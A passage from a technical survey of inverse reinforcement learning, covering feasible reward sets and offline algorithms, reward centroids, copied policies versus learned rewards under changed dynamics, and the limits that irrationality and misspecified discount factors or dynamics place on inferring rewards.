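With high probability, $\hat r$ is nowhere above the true reward $r$ for the same $V$ and $\zeta$. Suppose also that a policy optimal for $r$ has a value under $\hat r$ within $\epsilon$ of its value under $r$. An agent that optimises $\hat r$ does at least as well as that policy under $\hat r$, and at least as well under $r$ as it does under $\hat r$. It therefore loses at most $\epsilon$ under $r$. But the observer still doesn't know which $V$ and $\zeta$ are the expert's.

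RLP needs on the order of $H^4|S|^2C^\star/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C^\star$ measures how poorly the data cover the states that the evaluated policy visits. The online algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration, explores without using a reward, then applies RLP to the data it collects. It also needs only a polynomial number of samples. Lower bounds show that both algorithms are close to optimal, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is in this sense "not much harder than standard RL".

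### Rewards that surely fit and rewards that might

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) object that RLP makes the expert nearly optimal only if the policy that collected the data was close enough to the expert's. Yet an observer who has seen the expert's actions can always construct a reward that fits exactly by assigning 0 to those actions and −1 to all others, as with the fines discussed earlier.

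In this version of the problem, the expert has to be optimal only from the usual starting states, so its choices in states it never reaches don't matter. The data may not include the outcomes of some actions, so the observer reports two sets. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that fit under every transition model consistent with the data, and the *super-feasible set* contains those that fit under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and no observer can narrow the gap with the available data.

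Suppose the data contain only the expert's trajectories in the two rooms, starting in the cold one. The observer then doesn't know where staying in the cold room or leaving the warm one would lead.

| Reward | Truly fits | Surely fits | Might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for each action the expert avoids | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 in the warm room | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 in the warm room, 1 for staying in the cold room | yes | no | yes |
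| 1 in the cold room | no | no | yes |
| 10 for staying in the cold room | no | no | no |

The third reward fits because staying in the cold room delays the reward of 3. But the observer doesn't know where "stay" leads. If it also leads to the warm room, the expert would be passing up an extra reward of 1. The reward for cold might fit because every action might lead to the warm room, so that the expert couldn't avoid it. Because the rooms are deterministic, trying each missing action once would settle both cases.

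Lazzati and colleagues prove that the third row is typical. With data from a deterministic expert alone, every reward that surely fits gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. The observer can therefore never be sure that the expert gave up immediate reward for a later gain, which Lazzati and colleagues say brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioural cloning. If the observer also knows where an avoided action leads, the restriction no longer applies to that action, as long as it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

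Their algorithm IRLO estimates the expert's policy from one data set and the transition probabilities from another, then computes both sets as if the estimates were exact. Checking whether a given reward belongs to either set takes about $H|S|^2|A|$ operations. The number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, because the observer only has to see each state the expert visits. The accuracy depends on the data set used to estimate the transition probabilities.

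With limited data, IRLO may include a wrong reward in the smaller set, which should contain only rewards that surely fit. PIRLO prevents this, with high probability, by considering every transition model within a confidence region around the estimated one. It removes doubtful rewards from the smaller set and adds them to the larger one. This sorts rewards into those that fit, those that do not, and those that cannot be classified from the data. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO to check the output of other algorithms and demonstrate this on highway driving data.

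The bounds in the table omit logarithmic factors. The offline rows for IRLO and PIRLO also omit the data needed to see every relevant action at least once. AceIRL is an earlier online algorithm that Metelli and colleagues describe. In the last row, $\rho$ is the data-collecting policy's lowest probability of reaching any state and action that the expert visits at a given step.

| Method | Setting | Order of the upper bound |
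|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, 2021 analysis | generative model, discounted | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ |
| Uniform sampling, 2023 analysis | generative model | $H^3\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
| AceIRL | online | $H^5\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
| RLP | offline | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2C^\star/\epsilon^2$ |
| IRLO | offline | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
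| PIRLO | offline | IRLO's bound plus $H^6\lvert S\rvert/(\rho\,\epsilon^2)$ |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the methods measure error differently, and some count trajectories while others count single transitions. The 2021 analysis and AceIRL have only one factor of $|S|$ because they compare the sets at chosen rewards instead of at the worst one.

Every bound grows with the number of states, and *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) argues that existing algorithms for the feasible set don't scale to large problems. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues also responded to the set's limitations as a target, proposing to grade each reward by how far the expert falls short of optimal under it. Other work, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), extends feasible sets to imperfect experts.

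### Choosing from the set

An observer who wants to deploy an agent must choose one policy. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues tested several rules for picking a reward from the estimated set, using 200 random environments with rewards assigned to states. Error approached zero faster with maximum margin, feature matching and maximum entropy than with random choice. Random choice also improved as the set shrank, but it often picked rewards that barely distinguish good actions from bad ones.

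Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort such rules by what they do when the environment changes. Most algorithms use whichever reward their criterion selects, though it may be the wrong one. A cautious observer could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. This can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. It also requires a limit on the size of rewards, since otherwise the worst loss is infinite. As a compromise, Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss. As in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, this amounts to planning with the average reward.

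The average depends on which rewards it covers. Lazzati and Metelli prove that allowing every reward between −1 and 1 can favour some expert policies over others. In the two-room example, if all four action rewards are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the policy that always stays is optimal 14 per cent of the time, and each of the other three deterministic policies is optimal 29 per cent of the time. Lazzati and Metelli therefore limit the values and the penalties instead of the rewards, in a way that gives every deterministic policy the same share.

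The average reward, or centroid, then has a simple form. In the explicit formula, $V$ ranges symmetrically around zero, so it averages to zero. The penalties range from zero to some maximum, so they average to half of it. The centroid is therefore a penalty on each action that the expert avoids. In the states the expert visits, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for the others. In other states, where any action might have been the expert's, each action gets $1/|A|$. For a soft expert, $V$ again averages to zero, so the soft inversion formula gives a centroid of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

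The observer can compute the centroid without knowing any transition probabilities. For a deterministic expert, the result is exactly right with probability at least $1-\delta$ after $\log(|S_E|/\delta)/p_{\min}$ trajectories, if each is at least as long as the number of states. Here $|S_E|$ is the number of states the expert visits, and $p_{\min}$ is the probability that a trajectory includes the least visited of them. If the expert visits 100 states, $p_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, this comes to about 76 trajectories. For a soft expert, the number of trajectories also grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and in inverse proportion to the probability of the expert's rarest action.

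In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward. In a new environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid repeats the expert's actions wherever it can. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 10 × 10 grid where every arrow action reversed direction in the new environment. The policy resembled one designed to take each action in each state as often as the expert had, except that it gave equal weight to all visited states. In the rewired rooms, an agent that uses the centroid as its reward chooses "move" in the cold room and stays there.

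By contrast, Ramachandran and Amir's average reward for the two rooms still leads an agent to the warm room after the rewiring, because their prior covers only rewards assigned to states.

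## Learned rewards against copied policies, in the same and in changed environments

An agent that optimises the centroid repeats the expert's actions wherever it can. A classifier can copy those actions without learning a reward or solving a forward problem. In *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot and colleagues examined when the extra work is worthwhile, and their theorem and experiments led to different conclusions.

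### What copying guarantees

Suppose a classifier learns a policy $\pi_C$ from the expert's choices in states drawn from a distribution $\nu$, and disagrees with the expert at a rate $\epsilon_C$ there. Piot and colleagues prove that, for every reward $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\left[V^{\pi_E}_R(s)-V^{\pi_C}_R(s)\right]\;\le\;\frac{2\,C_\nu\,\lVert R\rVert_\infty\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The coefficient $C_\nu$ compares the states that the expert goes on to visit with the states in the data. It equals 1 if $\nu$ is the expert's long-run distribution. The bound holds for all rewards, including the expert's true reward, and doesn't require the expert to be optimal.

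The proof adds up what the copying agent would gain by taking the expert's action once and then returning to its own policy:

$$V^{\pi_E}_R(s)-V^{\pi_C}_R(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\left(Q^{\pi_C}_R(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi_C}_R(s_t)\right)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

The states and actions in this sum are the expert's. Each term is zero where the classifier would have chosen the expert's action, and at most $2\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ where it would not. If the expert starts from its long-run distribution, disagreements have probability $\epsilon_C$ at every step. Summing over the discounted steps gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

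For a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and an error rate of 5 per cent, the bound is 10, while the largest possible loss is 20. With $C_\nu=1$, the bound is informative only for error rates below $1-\gamma$, which is 1 per cent for a discount factor of 0.99. Syed and Schapire proved a similar result in 2010 for tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$. Piot and colleagues treat $H$ as $1/(1-\gamma)$ and find their bound slightly better. With $H=100$ and an error rate of 1 per cent, the earlier bound is 2,000 and theirs is 200.

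They then compare this result with SCIRL's theorem. SCIRL's bound contains the same classification term, but multiplies it by a coefficient that may exceed 1 and adds a term for errors in the estimated feature expectations. They conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorems bound different quantities. The classification theorem bounds how much worse the copied policy does than the expert under the true reward, while SCIRL's theorem bounds how far the expert falls short of optimal under the recovered reward. The expert's shortfall can be zero even when an agent trained on the recovered reward does badly under the true one. This can happen if the recovered reward is zero everywhere, since every policy is then optimal. The shortfall can also be large when the agent does well. Suppose the expert doesn't care which room it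 is in and picks actions at random, but the recovered reward gives 1,000 for the warm room. The expert then falls 500 short of optimal under the recovered reward, but an agent that optimises that reward loses nothing under the true one, because the expert has no preference between rooms.

In score-first methods, an agent that optimises the exact reward $Jq$ in the original environment behaves as the classifier does. The classification bound therefore applies to the agent unchanged, and computing the reward adds no error.

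### Three kinds of reward

Piot and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, 2 to 5 possible next states for each action, and a discount factor of 0.99. The expert's data was a single path of 50 to 500 steps. They compared a large-margin classifier with SCIRL and with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which also used 50 random paths of 10 steps. For each environment and path length, they drew 100 data sets and measured the fraction of the expert's value that the resulting policy lost, averaged over all starting states.

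| True reward | How they drew it | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | a normally distributed number for each state and action | classification, as the data grew |
| Sparse | a number between 0 and 1 for at most one state-action pair in 50, and 0 for the rest | SCIRL and relative entropy |
| State-only | a normally distributed number for each state, whatever the action | SCIRL and relative entropy, by more |

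Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how far ahead the expert has to look. With a dense reward, much of the difference between a good action and a bad one shows up immediately, and an agent that errs will find similar rewards in the next state. With a state-only reward, such as the warmth reward, every action in a state gets the same immediate reward, so the whole loss from a mistake depends on where it leads. A wrong move out of the warm room gets the same 1 as staying, and the loss of 0.5 comes afterwards. A classifier counts both kinds of mistake equally.

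The set-up also helped the reward methods, because Piot and colleagues used the true transition probabilities, which the classifier never used, to turn each recovered reward into a policy. The classifier had a separate score for each state and action, so it could only guess in states that the expert had not visited. A planner could still find a route from those states to a reward. Some of the reward methods' advantage may therefore come from the planning step rather than the recovered rewards.

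RCAL's classifier accounts for the dynamics and returns a policy directly, and it matched SCIRL on the highway. The advantage of reward methods in an unchanged environment may therefore come mostly from their use of the dynamics. The experiments in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* are consistent with this. Algorithms derived from the set-policy framework outperformed both standard imitation methods and standard inverse reinforcement learning, and gave more robust solutions than the trajectory-matching family. Because the framework leads to both imitation methods that use the dynamics and methods that return a reward, these results do not show that learning rewards is better than learning policies.

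### After the dynamics change

A copied policy performs worst when the environment changes. Piot and colleagues redrew the transition probabilities of each random environment 50 times, without changing which states an action could lead to. The reward methods planned again using the reward they had learned in the original environment, while the classifier kept its policy. For comparison, the researchers also ran the expert's original policy in the new environments, since no method that copies the expert can be expected to do better than a perfect copy.

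With the dense reward, the old policy lost little performance, and classification remained the better choice. With the sparse reward, SCIRL and relative entropy outperformed a perfect copy of the expert's policy once the expert's path was long enough. They needed less data to outperform it with the state-only reward. More demonstrations from the original environment would not have let a classifier catch up, because even a perfect copy would have been behind.

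These changes left every action with the same possible outcomes. Suppose instead that the two actions swap effects in the cold room only, so "stay" leads to the warm room and "move" does nothing. A copied policy still chooses "move" and remains in the cold room.

An agent with the reward that CSI derives from scores of 1 and 0 also keeps choosing "move". This reward is 0.5 for each of the expert's actions and −0.5 for the others, so choosing "move" forever earns a discounted total of 1, whereas going to the warm room and staying there would earn −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. An agent with the warmth reward takes the new route to the warm room. If the expert wanted warmth, the agent with CSI's reward loses 1 when it starts in the cold room, as much as the copied policy does.

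CSI's reward is nevertheless twice the warmth reward plus a shaping term, whose potential is 1 in the cold room and 3 in the warm one. But this shaping term was correct only for the old dynamics.

| State | Action | Warmth, doubled | Shaping before the swap | CSI's reward | Correct shaping after the swap | Correctly shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | move | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
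| s0 | stay | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s1 | stay | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| s1 | move | 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Shaping is harmless only if it uses the potential of the state that actually comes next. After the swap, the bonus for "move" is still based on the state that the action used to lead to. An observer who knew the potential could subtract the old bonus and compute a new one, but the potential can't be inferred from the expert's behaviour in the original rooms.

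The second version of AIRL restricts the reward to states, which solves the problem here because the only shaped versions of the warmth reward that depend on the room alone are the warmth reward plus a constant. But this restriction assumes that the expert's reward depends only on the room. If the expert had instead been avoiding fines, CSI's reward and the copied policy would both be right after the swap, and an agent with the warmth reward would lose 1 by paying a fine to reach a room that is no better.

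### Experts in several environments

An observer who watches the expert in more than one environment can drop that assumption. Cao and colleagues gave a condition under which two soft experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant, but their result requires the experts' exact policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines how far this result extends to a finite number of demonstrations. It defines a reward as *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if an agent that is soft-optimal for it loses at most $\varepsilon$ under the expert's reward in each environment.

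A counterexample shows that Cao and colleagues' condition is not enough. Two experts share a reward of 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.9. For the first expert, the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever it does. For the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount $\beta$. The condition holds for any $\beta$ above 0. But the experts' actions have so little effect on the next state that their behaviour hardly depends on their reward, and the opposite reward explains it almost as well. The first expert is optimal for the opposite reward, and the second falls short of optimal by an amount that goes to zero as $\beta$ does.

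In a third environment, an agent can choose to stay in the good state or leave. An agent with the reversed reward leaves about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent for an agent with the true reward.

To find out when this can't happen, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour relate losses to distances between rewards. Let $L_p(r,r')$ be what an agent loses under $r'$, entropy bonus included, if it is soft-optimal for $r$ and the dynamics are $p$. Let $d_p(r,r')$ be the distance between the two rewards after shaping one of them, under those dynamics, to bring it as close as possible to the other. Then

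$$c_1\,d_p(r,r')^2\;\le\;L_p(r,r')\;\le\;c_2\,d_p(r,r')^2,$$

provided that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability, which a random starting state ensures. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the environment and on which rewards the observer allows.

The left-hand inequality implies that if a soft expert is nearly optimal for the recovered reward, that reward is close to the true one, up to shaping. The right-hand inequality implies that an agent with the recovered reward does well in the same environment. An expert-optimality guarantee therefore implies an imitation guarantee for soft experts. The zero reward is not a counterexample, because a soft expert with any visible preference is suboptimal for it. The left-hand inequality fails for ordinary optimal experts, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be hard to prove for them without further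 restrictions.

The distance has to be small under the new environment's dynamics. The distance between the doubled warmth reward and CSI's reward is 0 in the original rooms and 1.34 after the swap in the cold room.

With two environments, the observer can combine two constraints. If each expert is nearly optimal, each environment confines the recovered reward to a narrow strip around the true reward and its shaped versions for that environment. The strips cross at the true reward, up to an added constant. If they have half-width $w$ and cross at an angle $\theta$, the farthest point of their overlap is $w/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the centre. Losses grow with the square of the distance, which explains the factor of $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$ in the transfer guarantee for two experts. Nearly parallel strips overlap over a long distance, which is the problem in the counterexample. The strips for the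 original rooms and for the version with a swap in the cold room cross at 37 degrees. The factor for watching an expert in both is therefore 10, twice the factor for the fully rewired rooms.

A single expert is enough if the new environment is similar to the old one. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma_{\mathcal R}},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\},$$

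where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the expert's shortfall under the recovered reward, $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed rewards, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the two environments' sets of shaping terms. The other two constants come from the inequality above, with $c_1=\sigma_{\mathcal R}/2$ and $c_2=1/(2\eta)$. If actions in the new rooms have the opposite effect 1 per cent of the time, $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$ is about 0.00006. The similarity that makes such an environment almost useless for a second demonstration also lets the old reward work well there.

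The weak point of the theory is its remaining constants, which grow exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a soft expert. If the two-room rewards lie between −1 and 1, the entropy bonus has weight 1, and the starting room is random, watching the expert before and after the swap in the cold room gives a bound of about 9 million times $\hat\varepsilon$. The bound gets worse as the expert becomes less random, because rare actions carry information about the reward. Using Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, makes action probabilities fall less steeply as an action gets worse and removes the exponential growth. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case conditions that suffice for transfer, and leave open whether weaker ones would also suffice.

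### Turning a planner into a reward learner

The theory assumes that the observer has found a reward for which all the experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour supply a way to find one with any *probably approximately correct* solver of the forward problem, meaning one that gets within a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability in a reasonable time. With $K$ experts, their meta-algorithm repeats the following steps:

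1. In each environment, use the solver to find a nearly soft-optimal policy for the current reward.
2. Run each policy and record how often it takes each action in each state.
3. Subtract the corresponding expert's frequencies, and add up the differences over all the environments.
4. Lower the reward in proportion to this sum, so that actions the experts take more often than the agents gain reward. If the absolute values of the rewards now sum to more than 1, replace the reward with the nearest one that satisfies this limit.

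The algorithm runs the trajectory-matching loop in several environments at once with one shared reward, then returns the average of all the rewards it has tried.

Averaging the rewards works because the experts' total shortfall is a convex function of the reward. Each expert's shortfall is the largest difference between a competing policy's return and the expert's. For any fixed competing policy, this difference is linear in the reward, apart from entropy terms that don't depend on the reward. The averaged reward's total shortfall is therefore at most the average of the total shortfalls across rounds. By a standard result for gradient steps, that average exceeds the lowest possible total by at most an amount proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The lowest total is zero, apart from sampling error and the solver's inaccuracy, because the true reward has a total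 shortfall of zero.

To bring every expert within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal, the algorithm needs on the order of $K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$ rounds and $K\log(|S||A|/\delta)/\hat\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations from each expert, where $\delta$ is the permitted risk of failure. For two experts in versions of the two rooms, with an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk, the paper's constants give about 102,000 rounds and 158,000 demonstrations from each expert. In each round, the algorithm solves two forward problems. An accuracy of 0.1 is not demanding, because returns are scaled so that none exceeds 1. Although the guarantee is complete in principle, these requirements and the large constants for transfer make it far from practical.

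Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran their experiments in a 6 × 6 grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent one cell further. One expert had a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The researchers drew ten random rewards and recovered them from 1,000 to a million demonstrations per expert. They tested the recovered rewards in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where each directional action moved the agent in the next direction around the compass.

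When stronger winds made the experts' environments differ more, the recovered rewards were, as the theory predicts, closer to the true ones and transferred better, especially to the grid with shifted actions. More demonstrations also brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, but many were needed. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the algorithm matches every accidental detail of the experts' recorded visits. They suggest describing the reward with fewer features.

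### Choosing where to watch the expert

When demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, an observer can choose the most informative environments. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily alter the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In November 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave the first method of this kind with a guarantee on the number of demonstrations. The method assumes that the expert's policy is soft and that the observer knows how random it is.

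The method measures how strongly the soft-optimal policy in each environment responds to small changes in the reward. For example, a change that amounts to shaping in the original two rooms has no effect on the policy there, but can affect it after the swap in the cold room. The method first visits each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment whose policy is most sensitive to the aspects of the reward that are still uncertain.

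After this warm-up, as long as not too many demonstrations are requested at a time, the largest loss across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on how many environments there are. For an observer who keeps cycling through the environments, the bound grows with their number, since most visits may be to redundant ones. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an additional term for aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce this term.

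The experiments directly compared learning rewards with copying policies. Each training set contained ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested every method in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded each method's largest loss. The table gives these losses, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, transfer was about equally difficult between any two training environments, while in the "uneven" sets the difficulty varied. Environment design, an earlier method, picks environments where the current reward is expected to do worst. RIME trains one policy to imitate experts under several dynamics.

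| Method | What it learns | Environments it learns from | Loss, even sets | Loss, uneven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | reward | several, chosen | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | reward | several, chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | reward | several, chosen | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | reward | all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | reward | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
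| GAIL | reward | one | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME | policy | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning | policy | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, copying the expert transferred better than learning a reward. GAIL did worst, as expected of a reward that only corrects one particular policy. Learning a reward from several environments was much better than behavioural cloning in the even sets. In the uneven sets, it was barely better when the observer watched the environments in turn, and clearly better only when the observer chose which one to watch. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed similarly on those environments.

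These results differ from those of Piot and colleagues, whose reward methods learned from one environment and transferred better than a perfect copy of the policy. In their successful tests, the true reward was sparse or depended only on the state, and the new dynamics kept every action's possible outcomes. In the 2026 experiments, the reward could also depend on the action, which allows a learned reward like the one CSI found in the two rooms.

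A second set of experiments used 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. Without its warm-up, the active method needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same loss that taking turns reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding, whereas copying its policy would only reproduce the wandering.

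The method works better without the warm-up that its proof requires, so the theory doesn't yet explain its best results. Each reward update also requires solving a forward problem for every environment used so far, and the researchers tested the method only where they could solve these problems exactly. The paper's related-work discussion describes a different approach by Hao and colleagues, also from 2026, for an observer who has data from one environment and already knows which environment the agent will move to. Their guarantee holds if the original data cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment.

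## When the expert does not choose as the method assumes

Every method so far inverts a rule that links reward to behaviour. The rule may be that the expert is optimal, that it is a soft expert, or that it errs in the way policy matching assumes. People follow none of these rules exactly. They put off unpleasant tasks, misjudge risks and forget things, and because these errors are systematic, more data doesn't average them away. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot infer both the rule and the reward from behaviour.

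### Reward and rationality together

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the expert's whole policy looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner returns the expert's policy for every reward. All five pairs in this table produce the behaviour of the expert that moves to the warm room and stays there.

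| Planner | Reward | What an agent does if it maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|
| maximises the discounted return | 1 in the warm room | goes to the warm room |
| minimises the discounted return | −1 in the warm room | goes to the cold room |
| ignores the reward and follows the expert's policy | 0 everywhere | anything |
| picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each of the expert's actions | copies the expert |
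| picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each of the expert's actions | does the opposite of the expert |

Watching the expert in a second environment can distinguish warmth from fines, but not the first two rows, because an agent that maximises a reward and an agent that minimises the negative of that reward behave identically in every environment. This ambiguity also exposes an agent to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy an agent adopts, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

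### Whether simplicity helps

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. They prove only the first of the two parts of their argument.

Applying the planner to the reward in the shortest pair that fits gives the expert's policy, and this step adds little code. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. Each of these degenerate pairs is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most a constant, which is small in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few symbols, so the true pair and its negative are about equally long.

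The second half, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the pair a person would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair contains information about how far each choice falls short of the best one. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they will pay for goods, and a reasonable pair would have to specify why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and the same person's judgements change with the order of the questions.

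One reply is that a reasonable planner-reward pair can be long and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If people plan towards rewards, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain their planner and their reward, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they are built from that program's output. The original argument would also seem to imply that physicists cannot separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, since they could put all of history into the laws and leave the initial conditions empty.

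This reply weakens the second half of the argument but doesn't rule out the negated reward, because a program that minimises reward can be as short as one that maximises it. An observer can exclude the pair of a minimising planner and the negated reward by assuming that agents prefer more reward to less. Other pairs would remain, such as one whose planner seeks reward in most matters and avoids it in one.

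Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The observer still needs them when asking the expert directly. If someone watching television says they would rather be exercising, the observer has to assume that they are sincere and know what they want.

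The ambiguity affects both strategies because both assume that the expert seeks reward. If an expert wants cold but always does the worst thing for itself, either strategy would infer that it likes warmth. If the observer knows the expert's bias, reward search is easier to adapt than a score-first method, because a biased planner can replace the optimal one in the inner loop. A score-first method needs a new formula that inverts the biased planner.

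### Which deviations do no harm

An observer who has settled on a rule can still ask how wrong it may be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let $f$ be the rule that the method assumes and $g$ the rule that the expert follows. With unlimited data, the method returns a reward $\hat r$ for which

$$f(\hat r)=g(r_E).$$

They call $f$ robust to $g$ if every such $\hat r$ is equivalent to the true reward $r_E$. The definition also requires that inference with $f$ would recover an equivalent reward if $f$ were correct, and that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces. Two rewards may count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The rankings agree exactly when the rewards differ only by a positive scale factor, reward shaping, and *redistribution*. Redistribution applies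 to rewards that depend on the next state, and moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

| Assumed rule | Harmless if only the optimal policies must be right | Harmless if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | no deviation | no deviation |
| Choice model of policy matching | any expert that takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | a different $b$ |
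| Soft expert | no simple description | a different $\sigma$ |

Under the optimal-expert rule, the observer assumes that every action is optimal. If an expert that wants warmth stays in the cold room out of habit, the observer concludes that staying there is optimal. The choice model allows for a much wider range of experts, including one that leaves the cold room 80 per cent of the time and stays in the warm room only 60 per cent of the time.

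Skalse and Abate's results are stated for rules, so the results apply to any algorithm that uses those rules, whether score-first or reward-search. But a score-first method such as CSI can discard some errors before it assumes optimality. If its classifier learns only the most frequent action in each state, and that action is the best one, occasional mistakes do not affect which policy is optimal for the exact reward $Jq$. Methods that use the soft inversion formula or maximum entropy rely on the exact action frequencies, so they lack this protection.

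Confusing the soft expert with the choice model, which looks similar, can reverse the inferred ranking of rewards. Suppose an agent can enter a room with one action that earns 1 or a room with ten actions that each earn 0, and the task ends after the agent acts in the room. With $\sigma=1$ and a discount factor of 0.5, a soft expert chooses the second room about 66 per cent of the time, because its ten options add an entropy bonus of log 10, or 2.3. An observer who assumes the choice model would wrongly conclude that the second room has the better reward.

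### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of these rules is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2022, but only for exact equivalence. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a nearly correct discount factor can give a reward whose optimal policies are not similar to those of the true reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022.

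The difference between two rewards can be measured by replacing each with the smallest reward that shaping and redistribution can produce from it, rescaling the results to length 1, and taking half the distance between them. This measure is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. It also bounds, up to a constant, how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

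If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, provided that actions affect what happens next. A guarantee of 0.5 is no better than that of a constant reward, which is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that distinguishes between policies. The same holds if the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong.

For example, suppose the expert wants warmth and has a discount factor of 0.51, but the observer assumes 0.5. The observer may then accept the reward in the earlier table of feasible rewards that gives 200 for leaving the cold room. An agent that optimises this reward with a discount factor of 0.51 makes the wrong choice in both rooms.

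Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem of misspecified dynamics with a grid where moves sometimes slip diagonally. An attempt to go right leads straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each outcome, and another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the expert behaves the same under either. An observer who wrongly believes that moves never slip would conclude that the first favours going right and the second discourages it. Rewards that depend only on the state and action can't be redistributed across outcomes in this way, but shaping under the wrong dynamics causes similar problems, as in the swapped cold room.

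For a score-first method, the size of the error follows from the inverse Bellman operator. If the scores are the expert's true Q-values and the observer uses $\hat\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$, the recovered reward is wrong by

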